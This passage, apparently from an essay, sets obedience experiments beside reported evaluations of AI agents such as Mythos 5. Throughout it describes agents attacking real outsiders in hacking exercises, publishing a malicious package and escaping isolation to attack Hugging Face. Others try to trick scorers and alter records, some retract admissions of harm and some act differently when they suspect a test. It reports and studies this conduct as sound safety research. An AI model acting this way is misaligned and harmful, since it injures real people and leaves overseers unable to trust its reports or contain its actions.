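When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the attack, signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its behaviour hardly changed. In one run it wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

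This resembles Holland's result, in which the teachers he had tipped off behaved like the rest. We know more about Mythos 5, because the edits did change what the model wrote about its situation. That change had little effect on its behavior, at least while the evidence left some room for doubt.

Results from the internal research model seem to show the opposite, since one sentence about whether the situation was real determined the model's behaviour in every run. This is the strongest evidence here that a stated belief can cause good or bad behaviour. But a sentence inserted into a model's reasoning may do more than supply a belief. Someone who reads "this company is real" in the middle of an attack can also infer that they are supposed to stop. Holland's warning to his teachers had a similar problem, because he also asked them to act like ordinary participants.

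In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort from the fact that its most recent model stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. When the researchers replayed that moment without any edits, the model stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of runs, so its good behaviour may have been luck. Milgram's critics and defenders both gave a lot of weight to single sessions, which nobody could rerun.

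Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference, but evidence that it had no permission to be there stopped most of the attacks. Milgram's defiant teachers who said that the learner should decide were also responding to a lack of permission.

When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder had come three turns earlier. The researchers suspect that the model continued partly because it had already started. They also gave the internal research model a command for abandoning the task without a penalty, and it used the command in every run within four turns of losing its original target. This suggests that some of the attacks came from having an impossible task and no accepted way out, a cause unrelated to belief.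 Milgram's teachers could leave, but the experimenter told them they had no other choice.

### Which came first, again

Milgram suspected that obedience had led participants to doubt the shocks were real, but he couldn't check this because he asked about belief only afterwards. Anthropic could question Mythos 5 at many points in the same 1,881-action session without the questions affecting what happened next.

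Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading a malicious package to a public software library, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect the real world. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package, around action 1,400. Meanwhile, evidence that the system was real kept accumulating. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence by itself took 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, while the model carrying out the attack did so for about 1%.

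This looks very much like the process Milgram suspected, but it isn't conclusive. The model also had more and more of its own text about a simulation to reread, and its answers jumped back to about 40% after it condensed its earlier work into a summary. So the wording of its notes, as well as its conduct, seems to have shaped what it said about reality.

The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described a question as a private note that the operators would not see, and 13% of the time otherwise. This is a small version of Orne's pact of ignorance. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

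Anthropic also looked for the belief inside the model, using a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, 44 showed an internal sign that the model took the situation to be real. The tool can produce false descriptions, and the company treats these results as weak evidence. Its researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

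The reports establish that Mythos 5 repeatedly said its targets were part of the exercise, that it could recognise the contrary evidence when it saw it in isolation, and that it never set out to test the question. They don't establish whether it believed what it said. In a person, this behaviour would fall somewhere between sincere belief and lying.

### Saying that a person is real and attacking him anyway

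In another case from July 2026, Mythos 5 was taking part in a hacking exercise run by the AI Security Institute when it tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the exercise, including the maintainer of a small software project. The model called them "personas". According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

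Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the point just before the attack, when the model was working from a summary of its earlier actions. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. For each number of additions, they let the model continue 25 times in a simulation. They also asked it separately whether attacking would do harm.

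From about four additions on, Mythos 5's output stated more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16 additions, the model still continued the attack in all 25 runs. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 runs.

This fits the finding that reminders lose their effect when they aren't the last thing the model has read, since the warnings were in a summary of earlier work. It also casts doubt on belief questions, because the same model, given the same information, said one thing when asked and did another when it had a task to finish. If people can do the same, a participant's sincere answer to Milgram's questionnaire may tell us what he thought when he considered the question, not what he was thinking when he pressed the switches.

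Järviniemi and colleagues found a gap of this kind in six of the seven models they compared, with Opus 5.5 the exception. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. The models could apparently answer that an attack would hurt someone while being less clear about who the maintainer was.

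### Whether newer models behave better

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common such attacks are. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and read its reasoning to see what held it back in the other runs:

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
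| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models that scored 0% did so for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be hard to carry out, so it might have attacked if the task had been easier.

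The newer Claude models look much better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of the test.

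They expect this suspicion to lower the rate of attacks and the thought that the surroundings are simulated to raise it. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack a real person, while the newer Claude models' rates may be too low.

In a similar set of simulations, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. For the newer models, these rates are much higher than the Institute's, partly because the automated system running the simulations was trying to provoke misconduct. In every harmful run, the model had written that something about the situation was fake. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots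 or actors.

A model that says it is in a simulation can still be dangerous to real people, since Mythos 5 said this when it was dealing with a real software library and a real maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That is sensible advice for deciding whether a model might do harm, but following it doesn't show how often the model would.

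### Agents that knew they had left the task

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a hacking test. The agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models had circumvented controls meant to keep them off the internet.

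Many of these agents had impossible tasks and wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They wrongly thought it would check their records to see how they had found the flag, and they researched ways to alter those records. So they had no doubt that they were in a test, but they took it for a test of whether they could get the flag and worked to satisfy the scorer. We would expect this of a model that recognises a test but misjudges what the test's makers want to see.

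METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. That counts against the explanation that they mistook Hugging Face for their target. It doesn't by itself show that they thought they were harming anyone, because an agent could know it had gone beyond its task and still assume that everything it could reach was a copy.

### When the safeguards are missing

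When the Institute's researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying that he wasn't. One was that he used AI coding tools, as many programmers do. In some answers it cited the clock's date of 2026 as a sign of staging, although it was in fact 2026. It also argued that he couldn't be an outsider because an exercise would never authorise an attack on one: "Responsible exercise authors stage such personas rather than pointing operators at strangers."

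This is Orne and Holland's paradox, with the designers of the exercise in place of the experimenter. Järviniemi and colleagues call the model's reasoning circular, because it assumes that the designers meant the model to attack the maintainer. Milgram's teachers had much better grounds to infer that the learner was safe, because the experimenter ordered each shock and sat in the room while they gave it. Nobody had ordered Mythos 5 to attack the maintainer, so the designers' good sense was no evidence that he was safe.

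Training may have encouraged the mistake. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to conclude that they are in one when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that it was in a simulation, which was true in those cases. Orne's student who said that psychologists always lie had also learned from experience to expect deception.

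In Sydney, Orne and Evans had put a sheet of glass between the volunteer and the snake. Anthropic's exercises had no such barrier between the models and real systems, and the people running them didn't know it. They had told the models that there was no internet access because they believed it. Mythos 5's package ran on 15 outside systems, and the model used what it learned from one of them to get into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 downloaded the records of real users and deleted an account. Sheridan and King had chosen to have their students shock a live puppy, but nobody had decided to put the people affected by Anthropic's exercises at risk.

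The postal clerk trusted an assurance that happened to be true, but such trust works only if someone else is checking. Anthropic says Claude should behave appropriately when other layers of protection fail. It was therefore relying on the model as one of its safeguards, while the model reasoned that the exercise must already be safe.
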